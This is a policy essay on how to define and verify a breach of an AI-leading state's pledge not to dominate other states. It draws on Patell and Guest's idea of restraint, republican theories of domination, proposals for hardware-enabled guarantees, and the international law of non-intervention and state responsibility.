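# What would break a promise by an AI-leading state not to dominate others

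## What the pledge would promise and why a leading state might make it

A non-domination pledge is a state's promise not to use superior artificial intelligence (AI) to impose its will on other states. It matters most coming from the AI-leading state, meaning the state whose government or companies have the most capable AI systems. For now that is probably the United States. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported in the autumn of 2026 that Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, considers the United States ahead but China close enough to believe it can catch up.

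Suppose that civil servants in state B rely on AI models supplied by state A to draft laws and assess taxes, and engineers rely on them to balance the power grid. A has promised not to dominate B. What could A do that would break the promise?

A could use economic pressure, threatening a tariff on B's exports unless B changes its vote in an international body, when B cannot find another market of that size. It could put conditions on access, renewing B's licences for models, chips and cloud computing only if B expels a telecoms firm from a rival country. It could mount a cyber operation, in which its intelligence service enters the control software of B's power grid and either cuts the power or stays there for years without changing anything. It could also try to influence public opinion in B, by using AI to tailor messages to each voter or by slightly biasing the answers that A's models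 give to B's journalists and schoolteachers.

Each of these resembles ordinary conduct or an honest mistake. Governments raise tariffs to protect their own steelworkers. Suppliers of dangerous technology ask where it will end up. Engineers authorised to work on control software install a faulty update and cause a blackout. Governments openly broadcast to foreign audiences. If A's promise says only "we will not dominate B", B will call A's conduct domination, A will call it ordinary policy, and both readings will fit the wording.

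### Why a leader might tie itself down

Other states would obviously want a leading state to promise not to dominate them. The leading state's motive is less obvious, but Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that making the promise could serve its own security.

"Powerful AI" here means systems that outperform humans across most or all cognitive tasks. The United States might build such systems well before anyone else, because a small lead in AI could compound into a large one. A state that alone had them might design new kinds of weapon, carry out devastating cyber-attacks or run unusually skilful influence operations. Some writers even expect it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

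A government that expects a competitor to reach such a position, and to use it, has a reason to strike while it still can, which scholars call preventive war. It might even accept a risk of nuclear escalation, since it would believe the alternative is to lose the country. Patell and Guest propose that the leader reduce this fear through what they call restraint, which means showing that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if it easily could. They argue that restraint benefits the leader and is not a concession to adversaries, because a war with a peer would badly damage the United States even if it won. The Cold War offers a partial precedent. They note that the United States at times structured its nuclear forces for stability with the Soviet Union and gave up some capacity to win a nuclear war.

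Patell and Guest think it is "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, because the leader would have to push the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require meeting several demanding technical conditions at once. The political scientist James Fearon is more sceptical in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that even artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or beats people across a broad range of tasks, would not give any state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons, or a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such a plan in real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, disconnect systems from networks and switch to other means of delivery.

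The case for a pledge holds even if the advantage is unreal. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Even if a disarming strike is impossible, the fear that a rival will soon be able to carry one out could prompt an attack. The case does require that fear to be strong, and the support for this is weaker, because the writers Patell and Guest cite disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is.

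Rivals' uncertainty also makes the leader's task easier. A rival may doubt that the advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would abuse it. If so, a little more reassurance may be enough to keep it from attacking. If the rival expects to catch up eventually, the promise has to last only until then.

This argument does not fully fit the case of A and B, though. Fear of preventive war is a reason to reassure states that can fight one, and B, whose grid runs on A's software, presumably cannot. Restraint in Patell and Guest's sense would also protect B only from what they call trampling, the use of a decisive advantage to undermine a country's survival. A would need other reasons to promise B anything more, and these would most likely be commercial. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, argues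 that competition for markets between Washington and Beijing could create leverage for emerging technological powers such as India. A buyer with two possible suppliers can ask each of them what it will promise. B loses much of that leverage once it has moved its ministries to one supplier's systems, so it has good reason to settle the wording of the promise before it signs.

### Believing the promise and recognising a breach

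Other states may not believe a pledge, which is a problem of credibility, or they may believe it but have no way to tell that the leader has broken it, which is a problem of definition.

Patell and Guest write mainly about credibility. A rival has to judge how the United States would behave with far more power than it has today, and its present conduct is poor evidence of that. Penalties that look heavy now may look trivial to a much richer country. Officials leave, and those who stay may change their minds once domination becomes possible. A public promise puts the leader's reputation at stake, but Patell and Guest think this is probably not enough to make the promise credible by itself, and they go on to look for signals that require a greater sacrifice.

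Suppose, however, that B fully trusts A's promise. A's suppliers then triple the price of model access, and B cuts its hospital budget to pay. Despite its trust, B cannot tell whether A has broken the promise unless it knows whether the promise covered prices, whether it covered the decisions of A's companies, and whether it matters what A hoped to gain from the increase.

The promise's credibility also depends on knowing what would break it. Reputation restrains a government only if others can tell when it has broken its promise, and stronger devices have the same requirement. In the escrow arrangement that Patell and Guest discuss, the United States would place something valuable, perhaps a large stock of AI chips, in a jurisdiction over which it has little control. The authorities there could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its commitment, so they would need to know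 what counts as a breach. An attack on a country's survival may be a clear breach, but it is less clear whether a new clause in a software licence would be one.

An exact definition can still miss what it was meant to cover. Patell and Guest find an example in a 2014 US war powers bill, which Congress never enacted. The bill defined a "significant armed conflict" as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, or that the president expects to last that long. Those criteria suit wars fought by people, but a first strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no human service members and end well within a week.

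Someone also has to apply the definition to events. Suppose B's grid fails for six hours on the night before its parliament votes on a treaty with A's main rival. B's engineers collect the logs, preserve the software and ask A's supplier for maintenance records. This is monitoring, which means gathering evidence about whether a state is keeping its promise. Verification means judging from that evidence whether the state has kept it. B could monitor thoroughly and still be unable to verify, for instance because the logs fit a faulty update as well as they fit sabotage.

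Attribution means showing both whose operators carried out the act and that their actions legally count as A's. The legal part is difficult for AI because private companies build most of the leading systems. Patell and Guest answer that governments may buy capabilities from those companies or form closer ties with them, and that rivals may assume a link in any case. They quote a finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human Go players, as an extension of US state power. Such beliefs among rivals can lead to war, but they would not show that a government had broken its pledge.

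The factual half is hard because states sometimes deliberately conceal their involvement. Patell and Guest cite the US legal definition of covert action as government activity to influence "political, economic, or military conditions abroad" where the government intends its role to stay hidden. Much of what A could do to B would fit that definition. Mueller argues that if an AI project is attacked, the source of a large missile strike is obvious, but cyber-attacks and sabotage may stay covert, and that a threat to retaliate loses much of its force when the victim cannot identify the attacker.

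### What existing texts already promise

Patell and Guest mention that the United States has publicly pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty, their right to govern themselves, in the United Nations Charter of 1945 and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. They suggest that a leading state could build on these pledges by writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how they intend an AI system to behave. They also sketch a vow in which a government would promise to use powerful AI only in ways that do not undermine other countries' sovereignty.

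Sovereignty is a good foundation for a pledge because governments of every kind claim to honour it, but it is a much weaker test of conduct. B exercised its sovereignty when it signed the supply contract, and A exercises its own when it decides what its companies may export and on what terms. If A refuses to renew the licences until B changes a policy, B can complain that A is meddling in its government, and A can answer that it is merely running its own. Both are appealing to sovereignty, so the principle alone does not settle which of them is right. Developers would have the same trouble with a model specification. They could easily train a system to refuse a request to plan a coup abroad. It would be harder to decide how the system should handle a request to draft a negotiating position that exploits B's dependence on A's cloud services, a case that nobody in 1945 or 1972 had reason to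 think about.

China proposed a Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025. The director of a cyberspace-governance institute at Fudan University, writing in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, highlights its measures on risk testing, information sharing and emergency response to safety threats. A state could carry out all of these measures and still pressure B over its licences.

The same article comes closer to the subject of domination when it discusses US policy. The director argues that Washington treats a narrowing technological gap as an actual injury to US security, and a competitor's room to develop as something it may curtail at will. The language of arms control could then help lock existing disparities into international rules. This is advocacy in a state outlet, so it is evidence of how one Chinese scholar reads American intentions but weak evidence of what those intentions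 are. The worry about locked-in disparities also applies to a non-domination pledge, however. An agreed list of forbidden acts lets the leader keep its lead, and a leader that drafts the list may omit its favourite instruments.

### Where talks between the United States and China stand

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, though on a narrower subject than domination. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first round took place in September within the two countries' trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

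Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced an agreement to set up a channel for incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", in the words of a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same agreement but calls the subject AI.

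The two governments had not agreed on what counts as an incident, even though neither gains much from confusion about accidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The Tribune draws a comparison with the Cold War hotline of 1963, which worked because both sides understood what a nuclear incident looked like. "Domination" should be harder to define, since a leading state will want a narrow definition and everyone else will want a broad one. States in B's position are also not party to the channel.

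Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached an understanding on human control of military AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding did not appear in any written statement. The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from UDN, gave 27 November as the date for the next round of the AI dialogue.

The September fact sheet also describes the two countries as building a relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Three days later, both presidents spoke of keeping up the positive momentum. The three terms in the fact sheet are too vague to determine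 whether the chip rules broke the September agreement or fell outside it.

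## Three meanings of domination and what each would forbid

A leading state that promises not to dominate others could mean at least three things. On the survival reading, it promises not to threaten another state's existence. On the coercion reading, it promises not to force choices that another state is entitled to make freely. On the capacity reading, it promises not to hold unchecked power over another state, even if it never uses that power. The survival reading forbids far less than the other two, since the leading state could keep that promise for fifty years while dictating another state's foreign policy.

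### Threats to another state's survival

Patell and Guest use "restraint" in a sense that matches the survival reading. Their concern with preventive war is also the best argument for reading the pledge this way. A government might go to war to avoid conquest, but probably not to avoid a tariff, so a promise about survival addresses the fear most likely to start a war. The leader also gives up little, only the option of trampling other states. Perhaps no leader would sign anything broader.

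Survival is ambiguous, though, because a country can lose its independence without disappearing. Suppose A installs a government in B that takes instructions from A, but B keeps its flag, borders and seat at the United Nations. A has kept its promise if survival means existing as a state, but has broken it if survival means self-government. Patell and Guest write of both a country's survival and existential threats to its sovereignty, so their wording could support either meaning. Defining survival as self-government would bring the promise some way towards the coercion reading.

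The drawback of the survival reading is that it permits nearly everything else A could do to B, from tariff threats to tailored election messages.

### Forced choices

The coercion reading covers this lesser pressure. To apply it, B needs to know what counts as interfering with a state's choice. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), the political philosopher Philip Pettit says one agent can interfere with another by removing an option, by replacing it with a penalised version, or by misrepresenting the options through deception, manipulation or bluff. A would remove an option if it blacked out B's parliament on the day of a treaty vote, penalise one if it threatened a tariff, and misrepresent one if it forged intelligence to persuade B's ministers that the treaty had a secret clause.

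Not every penalty can count as a breach, however. In one of Pettit's examples, a state wants to annex a territory and faces economic sanctions if it does. The sanctions change its options just as A's tariff threat changes B's, but few people would say that they dominate it. Pettit answers that states need protection only in what he calls their sovereign liberties, the choices that all peoples could exercise at the same time. These do not include interfering with other peoples by military, economic or diplomatic means, except perhaps in retaliation, or taking more than a fair share of common resources such as fish stocks.

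B's sovereign liberties would presumably include voting as it chooses in an international body, but not using A's models to design a pathogen. Many decisions are harder to classify, such as whether B may resell A's chips to A's rival, and Pettit expects states to settle the list only through long debate and compromise. That is realistic, but it gives little help to someone drafting a pledge now. International lawyers face much the same task of deciding which choices are protected when they apply their own test for coercion.

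The coercion reading covers most of what B fears, and it leaves A free to be rich, inventive and well armed. It also means that A breaks the promise only by doing something, so investigators know roughly what to look for.

Its weakness is that weak states adapt before anyone threatens them. B's foreign minister knows that A could let the software licences lapse, so she votes with A and drops a plan to tax A's cloud companies. A gets what it wanted without threatening B or forcing it to do anything.

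### Unchecked power

Pettit belongs to a school of political theory that treats the minister's position as a loss of freedom in itself. Its members call themselves republicans, after a tradition that goes back to Rome and is unrelated to the American party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives a standard example, a slave owner who mostly leaves his slaves alone. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, these slaves would be fairly free, and a slave would become freer as he got better at flattering his master. Republicans find that absurd and say that a person is unfree whenever someone else holds uncontrolled power over them, even if that power is never used.

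The same entry extends the idea to an empire that neglects one of its colonies. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that the American colonies were still in servitude, though lightly governed, because a power that could make them pay one penny could also make them pay their last. B could make the same argument about its licences.

Frank Lovett, another republican, analyses domination in terms of dependence, an imbalance of power and arbitrariness. B depends on A if leaving A's systems would harm it too much. Power is imbalanced if B cannot do to A what A can do to B. Arbitrariness is harder to define. In *What counts as arbitrary power?*, Lovett argues that power stops being arbitrary when effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably control it. Other republicans want the people affected to control it themselves. Pettit illustrates this with a woman who gives a friend the key to her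 drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on a day's notice. He can refuse her a drink, but only because she arranged it.

These definitions suggest ways for A to reduce its power over B without giving up its technology. A could help B keep a second supplier, which would reduce B's dependence. It could also publish the grounds on which it may refuse a licence and let an independent court hear appeals, which might satisfy Lovett. Republicans who want the people affected to have control would also expect B to have a say in those grounds.

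A cannot fix the problem by promising to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that republicans deny that self-restraint by the powerful reduces domination at all. Pettit insists on checks from outside. A non-domination pledge is a form of self-restraint, so if A signed one on the capacity reading and changed nothing else, it would be in breach immediately. It would need to put something under someone else's control, as in the escrow arrangement for AI chips. Even that might not be enough, since Patell and Guest concede that an aggressive leader with powerful AI might take the chips back by force.

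The republican account also affects whose power the pledge limits and whose freedom it protects. In *What is a Free State?*, Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni argue that the unchecked power that comes with globalisation lets companies and other non-state actors, as well as other governments, dominate states. Pettit's example is a multinational that hints it will relocate unless a country cuts its corporation tax. An AI supplier that could switch off B's ministries would have far more power than that, so a capacity pledge that bound only A's government would leave out much of the problem.

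Republicans disagree about whose freedom counts. Pettit cares about the freedom of states because of the people who live in them. If A can dictate B's laws, B's voters do not control those laws. He therefore reserves the claim to non-domination for states that represent their citizens. Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, objects that whoever dominates a state also dominates its people, whether or not it represents them, because they lose their basic power to decide how to constitute themselves politically. Her view is much safer for a pledge, because Pettit's condition would let the leading state declare that a one-party rival did not qualify for protection, and that rival may be the state most afraid of being dominated.

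### Power that will probably never be used

Several philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue against republicans that freedom from domination is just secure freedom from interference, an objection that goes back to William Paley in 1785. If they are right, B should ask how likely A is to interfere. If A's voters, courts and exporters are all sure to resist cutting B off, B has lost very little. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but never would, and saying that he dominates them seems to make the word trivial.

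Pettit replies that some ways of making interference unlikely are better than others. A slave with a kind master may be fairly safe, but he remains under the master's power. Republicans care much more about removing that power than about improving the master's character. This matters for an AI pledge because A's good character today is no guide to how a later, more powerful government would behave.

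The critics could accept this and say it only shows the risk was higher than B thought. The two sides would then probably recommend many of the same safeguards, such as a second supplier and an independent court, but they would still disagree about what counts as a breach. The critics hold that A wrongs B when it interferes or makes interference more likely, while republicans hold that A wrongs B for as long as nothing outside A's will prevents it from interfering.

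Thomas Simpson raises a different objection. Republicans believe that citizens can keep a government in check without formal organisation, since they could fill the streets if it provoked them. Simpson asks whether, if a crowd that has not yet formed counts as powerful, every professor is dominated by students who might one day join forces to chase her from campus. Lovett answers that a group has this kind of power only when its members have solved the problem of acting together or are about to. The students don't have it, because they have no reason to expect that others would join in. Wealthy diners who want a homeless man thrown out of a smart restaurant do, because they can count on the other diners and the staff.

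Simpson's objection does not help A much, because a single government does not need to recruit a crowd. A might argue that its power is checked because the rest of the world could always agree to embargo it. By the standard in Lovett's answer, that would be a real check only if other states had already arranged the embargo or were close to doing so.

The political theorist Ian Shapiro's counterexample is harder to dismiss. A playground bully could beat up any of the smaller children, but everyone knows he attacks only the black children. Does he dominate the white children just as much? Similarly, a leading state might be able to cut off every customer but have pressured only its rivals. Its allies would have a weaker complaint than its rivals, and the capacity reading in its plainest form cannot explain why.

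One solution is to count unused power as domination only after the state has used it on someone in a similar position. The *Domination* entry describes an employee who obeys his boss because the boss has fired his colleagues, though the boss has never threatened him. If A has already cancelled another customer's licences over a vote, B's silent compliance is easier to blame on A. Under this rule, a leader that had never used its power would not count as dominating anyone, but the first victim would have no protection. Philosophers have also paid little attention to how recent the earlier case must be.

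### Limits on conduct and limits on the lead

Proposals for AI agreements raise the same dispute over whether to judge a leader by its conduct or by its power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines what states could promise each other if AI chips carried a processor that could prove how the chips had been used. It distinguishes sovereignty guarantees, under which a state may pull ahead but must not use its AI to threaten others' sovereignty, from balance-of-power guarantees, which stop it from pulling too far ahead.

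Aarne and Petrie offer two versions of a sovereignty guarantee. In one, a state promises not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. This protects nuclear powers and the allies they defend, so B would gain nothing unless it had a nuclear-armed ally. In the other, a state promises not to deploy powerful non-nuclear offensive weapons that would threaten others, which would protect B too. They suggest that an AI-controlled drone might be trained to refuse offensive missions, although they call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report. They also admit that the line between offense and defense is hard to draw, since a state might describe a strike on missiles inside its enemy's territory as defensive.

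Both versions fit the survival reading fairly well. The promise about offensive weapons also covers some coercion, because a state without such weapons cannot threaten to use them. Neither version would stop A from threatening tariffs or refusing a licence.

Balance-of-power guarantees are closer to the capacity reading. States could cap the computing power used to train a model, share leading models at a reasonable price, or move all frontier development into a joint project. They could also give each bloc the ability to disable much of the other's AI computing. Aarne and Petrie do not expect anyone to use this ability regularly. It is meant to let states that have fallen behind press the leader to slow down or share.

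Leaders would much prefer to give sovereignty guarantees than to accept a limit on their lead, because the limit would mean giving up the lead. Lagging states may prefer the limit. Suppose a laggard lets the leader race ahead in return for a promise not to build any technology that could foreseeably defeat its nuclear weapons. If somebody invents an unforeseen method years later, the laggard will have to renegotiate when it is enormously weaker, both economically and technologically. It would do better to bargain for a limit on the lead while its existing forces and markets still give it some leverage.

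A balance between great powers would not necessarily satisfy the capacity reading. Aarne and Petrie have in mind a balance among some set of major states, but if A and its main rival were exactly matched, B could still be at the mercy of both. The matched powers might also dominate each other. Andreas Schmidt argues that two equally skilled gunslingers do, since either could end the other's choices altogether, and two blocs that can switch off each other's computers seem to be in a similar position. Callum Zavos MacRae replies that to complain of domination is to complain of unequal status, and the gunslingers have equal status. If he is right, parity would be enough to prevent domination between the two blocs, but not to protect B from them.

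The distinction between limiting a state's conduct and limiting its lead can also be unclear. Patell and Guest exclude the balance of power from their idea of restraint, but they consider a state that could use its powerful AI to develop strategic weapons and verifiably refrains from doing so. They ask whether that state has declined to acquire a decisive advantage or has acquired one and shown restraint, and they treat this as partly a matter of definition. A pledge would have to settle the definition, because on the capacity reading the state would be keeping its word only if it counted as having declined the advantage.

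### Three cases

The three cases below show how far the readings diverge. In the first row, the leader sabotages a rival's nuclear forces so that they cannot fire. In the second, it threatens B's exports over a vote in an international body. In the third, the leader becomes far richer than every other country because of AI, but threatens nobody.

| Case | Survival reading | Coercion reading | Capacity reading |
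|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a nuclear deterrent | Breach | Breach | Breach, beginning when the leader gained the unchecked power to do it |
| Trade threat over a vote | No breach | Breach | Breach, beginning before the threat, if B depends on the leader's market |
| Growth without threats | No breach | No breach | Breach towards any state that depends on the leader and cannot check it |

The sabotage would break the promise under the survival reading, even though a state can survive the loss of its missiles. Restraint means not posing an existential threat, and a leading state that has just destroyed its rival's means of retaliation poses one, whatever it plans to do next.

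The verdict is less certain if the leader achieves the same result with a perfect missile shield on its own territory. Patell and Guest are interested in "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, because nobody could use them to strike first. A perfect missile shield would meet that condition, but it would also leave the rival unable to retaliate if the leader attacked with other weapons. Aarne and Petrie name advanced missile defence as a technology that would undermine deterrents, so the shield would break their nuclear guarantee. A survival pledge should therefore specify whether it protects the deterrent itself or only forbids attacks on it.

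The trade threat separates the survival reading from the other two. Pettit suggests testing for domination by asking whether the representatives of different peoples can talk straight to each other. If B's ambassador has to adopt what Pettit calls the "mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant", something is wrong. The test works even if A never puts its threat into words. But it is easy to abuse, because diplomats flatter each other for many reasons and B could present ordinary courtesy as evidence of fear.

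Under the capacity reading, a leader that grew powerful without threatening or harming anyone would still be in breach towards every country that relied on it. Few governments would sign a promise on those terms, and one that did would have little reason to behave well afterwards. If A is already in breach because it is powerful, it loses nothing more under the pledge by making the tariff threat. A workable capacity pledge would probably have to name particular duties that A could meet, such as keeping B able to change suppliers.

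Even then, wealth alone does not breach the promise. A country that buys little from A and can trade elsewhere does not become A's subject just because A has grown rich. But wealth and domination are hard to keep separate for long. Lovett (2016), in *Should Republicans be Cosmopolitans?*, argues that other republicans have not fully understood how economic inequality and poverty are related to domination, and that reducing them abroad matters as much as reducing them at home. As A's companies outgrow everyone else's, B may be left with no other supplier, even though A never set out to trap it.

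Patell and Guest contrast a United States that tramples its adversaries and rules as a tyrant with one that simply outgrows and out-innovates them, and they treat the second as benign. But they also warn that a state with a decisive advantage might outgrow the international system and stop caring much about its reputation there. Even if B accepts that A's lead doesn't break the promise, it has reason to worry about the size of that lead, because the same growth weakens the penalties that would hold A to a promise about survival or coercion.

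## What must be shown before conduct counts as a breach

Suppose A gave its pledge on the coercion reading, and B now accuses it of a breach. The two governments could take their test from international law, which already forbids states to intervene in each other's affairs. This rule is customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. The UN General Assembly stated it most fully in the Friendly Relations Declaration, adopted without a vote in 1970, which provides that no state may use economic, political or other measures to coerce another into subordinating its sovereign rights. The Declaration does not bind states by itself, but the International Court of Justice treats it as a sound account of the custom.

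The Court's best-known ruling on the subject is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). Nicaragua complained that the United States had armed, trained and paid the contras, a rebel army fighting its government, and had mined its ports and cut off its trade. The Court described prohibited intervention as coercion over matters that each state may "decide freely".

A pledge could use this test without being legally binding. B could not sue A over a political promise, but it could ask whether the matter was B's to decide, whether A used coercion, whether the conduct was really A's, and whether A had an excuse. It could also ask whether acts that look harmless individually add up to a breach.

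### The matter affected

Lawyers call the matters a state may decide freely its reserved domain. The Court's examples were the choice of a political, economic, social and cultural system, and the making of foreign policy, but smaller decisions belong there too. When the first Trump administration pressed governments around the world to keep the Chinese firm Huawei out of their 5G networks, it was interfering with a choice those governments were free to make. A would be doing the same if it told B to expel a rival's telecoms firm. B would still have to show that A had used coercion, since governments may try to persuade each other about anything.

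The reserved domain ends where a state's legal obligations begin, so its size varies from one state to another. Helal (2019), in *On Coercion in International Law*, compares several cases. The United States has few international obligations about how it runs its elections, so they fall largely within its reserved domain. Poland and Hungary accepted duties about the rule of law when they joined the European Union, so the EU did not intervene unlawfully when it disciplined them for breaking those duties. No general rule of international law forbids nuclear weapons, and North Korea has left the treaty against their spread. But the UN Security Council has ordered it to dismantle its nuclear programme, so demanding that it do so does not intrude on its reserved domain.

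Few treaties so far restrict what a state may do with AI, so most of B's decisions about AI are probably protected, but that protection could shrink. Suppose A threatens B's exports until B signs a treaty promising never to use a rival's models. The threat would interfere with B's reserved domain, because B is free to decide which treaties to join. Once B has signed, however, A could say that any further pressure merely enforces an obligation. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained by unlawful force or threats of force. Many governments wanted to add economic pressure, but, as Helal recounts, they got only a separate declaration condemning it, so B would have trouble escaping the treaty. A pledge could close this gap by barring A from relying on obligations it obtained through pressure.

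### Two forms of coercion

The Court called coercion "the very essence" of prohibited intervention but never defined it. Threatening an invasion is clearly coercion, and so is funding a rebel army. For the many cases between these and a friendly conversation, it helps to distinguish two ways coercion can work.

Coercion by extortion changes a state's choice through a demand backed by threatened or actual harm. For example, state A tells state B to vote against a treaty or lose its software licences. B can still vote for the treaty, but it would then lose the licences. Coercion by loss of control takes away a state's ability to carry out its choice, as A would if it cut the power to B's parliament on the day of the vote. A would have made no demand, and B might think the power had failed by accident.

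| What B has to show | Extortion | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | A demanded something within B's reserved domain | None needed |
| Harm | A threatened or imposed a cost, perhaps in an unrelated area | A's act directly removed B's control over a protected matter |
| Intent | A meant to make B comply | Disputed |
| B's knowledge | B knew of the threat, or it could not have worked | None needed |
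| Threshold | Disputed: force, unlawful harm or severe harm | Disputed, but severity is the most workable test |

Courts and governments have not clearly adopted this distinction, so it remains an interpretation of the law. But limiting coercion to extortion would exclude cases that states already accept as intervention. The General Assembly and the Court both treated support for rebels as intervention without requiring a demand. The British attorney general has also said that a disruptive cyber operation might be coercive even if nobody can identify a specific thing it forced the victim to do.

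Intent is usually easy to prove in a case of extortion, because a threat has to reach its target to work. Some threats are veiled. Russian officials denied until February 2022 that they were threatening Ukraine with war, but the army they had gathered on its border made the threat clear. A bluff also counts, because the relevant intent is to change B's decision, and A can have that intent without meaning to carry out the threat.

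When a state loses control of an operation, whether it has committed a breach can depend on its intent. Suppose A plants malware in B's military command network, and it spreads by accident to the ministry that pays pensions. New Zealand and Germany both hold that intervention requires intent, although New Zealand accepts that investigators may sometimes infer it from the effects. On their view, A has not coerced B over its pensions, though it may have broken other rules. Without an intent requirement, the rule would be so broad that a factory in A might count as an intervention if it polluted B's rivers and forced B to spend money on cleaning them. But requiring intent lets A plead accident whenever B's evidence is thin. A pledge could partly address both concerns by requiring A to repair accidental damage but counting only intended damage as a breach.

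The amount of harm needed is even less settled. A cautious government could limit coercion to force and other acts that states have specifically agreed to include. This definition would be clear but would add little to the existing ban on force. Caroline Krass, then general counsel of the US Defense Department, argued that a separate rule against intervention makes sense only if it also covers some acts short of force.

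Another option is to count any harm that A has no right to inflict, such as breaking a trade treaty or jailing B's citizens as bargaining chips. Helal defends a version of this test, defining unlawful intervention as the pursuit of unlawful ends by unlawful means and judging the means by their legality, not their effect. The broadest option would also count lawful harm if it is severe enough. Only this test could cover A's refusal to renew a licence that it never owed B. The central dispute about economic pressure is whether such lawful measures can coerce.

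Helal has good arguments against judging coercion by its results. Nobody can be sure why a government changed course. When North Korea agreed to "complete denuclearization" in 2018, it may have been yielding to pressure or following its own plan. Under a test based on results, Austria-Hungary's 1914 ultimatum to Serbia also wouldn't count as coercion, because Serbia rejected it. Krass similarly argued that states with strong defences would lose the right to complain because they had held out.

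These arguments defeat a test based on whether B gave in. They are weaker against a test based on how much harm A threatened or caused, because harm can be severe even when the victim resists. The US embargo has cost Cuba a great deal without bringing down its government. Helal also wants a single standard for all states, whatever their strength or wealth. The severity test cannot meet that requirement, because a threat that would ruin San Marino might hardly affect the United States. In a pledge against domination this looks like an advantage, since B wants protection because it is dependent. But A would need to know a good deal about B's economy to know exactly what it had promised.

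For loss of control, severity would distinguish an operation that cripples a country's vaccine distribution from a minor intrusion into its health system. Failed attempts should probably count as breaches too. If state A pays state B's generals to overthrow their government and the police foil the plot, A has still tried to take away B's choice of government.

### Whose act it was

B must also show that the conduct was A's. *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, contains the standard tests. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as ministries and intelligence services (Article 4). It is also responsible for the conduct of private people or groups acting on its instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8), and for conduct that it later acknowledges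 and adopts as its own (Article 11).

A breach requires an act by A itself, such as its export office refusing B a licence. If a private AI supplier in A triples its prices to please its shareholders, A has not acted, although B suffers just as much. The increase becomes A's act if officials ordered it, and may become A's act if the government later adopts it, for instance by announcing that the higher price will stay until B changes its vote. Welcoming the increase would probably not be enough.

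Control is hard to prove. In *Nicaragua*, the Court would not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States without proof that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. By that standard, a large government contract would not make a developer's decisions A's own.

B may have a stronger case if it points to something A's government did itself. The Court found that the United States had intervened by funding, training and arming the contras, so Nicaragua did not need to show that Washington had directed each attack. Similarly, a regulation that orders companies to cut B off is A's own act, even if the companies' engineers close the accounts.

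That still leaves informal pressure. A few developers may depend on their government for permits and contracts, and an official's hint could work as well as an instruction while leaving no record. A pledge could go further than the law here if A promised to stop its companies from coercing other states. The pledge would also need to address AI systems that act without anyone's authorisation, which the Commission did not have in mind in 2001.

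Under the International Law Commission's articles, if state A leaves state B no effective choice but to break a treaty with a third country, A is responsible for the breach. The Commission thought that serious economic pressure could have this effect.

### Good aims and earlier wrongs

The General Assembly wrote in 1970 that no state may intervene "for any reason whatever". Taken literally, this rules out coercion even in a good cause. Yet governments often use pressure for ends that many people support, as when they imposed sanctions on Russia for invading Ukraine. Under this rule they can't defend their coercion as justified, so they tend to deny that it is coercion. Whether a policy counts as coercion then depends on whether the speaker approves of it.

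The reserved domain offers a more honest solution. Russia has no right to invade Ukraine, so pressure to make it stop does not interfere with a choice Russia is free to make. In the same way, A would not be intervening if it threatened to withdraw its models unless B's army stopped using them to spread incitement to genocide. A would still have to obey other rules, such as those protecting the population's access to food and medicine. It would also bear the risk of misreading B's obligations, in which case it would have interfered with B's reserved domain.

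This excuse covers only pressure to meet an existing obligation, however good the cause. Suppose A threatens to cut B off unless B adopts AI safety tests that no treaty requires. The tests may be sensible, and B's refusal may endanger other countries, but B is still free to refuse. If the threatened harm is great enough, A has broken its promise. A leading state might reasonably refuse to sign such a pledge unless it and B first agreed on some minimum safety duties, which would take those matters out of B's reserved domain.

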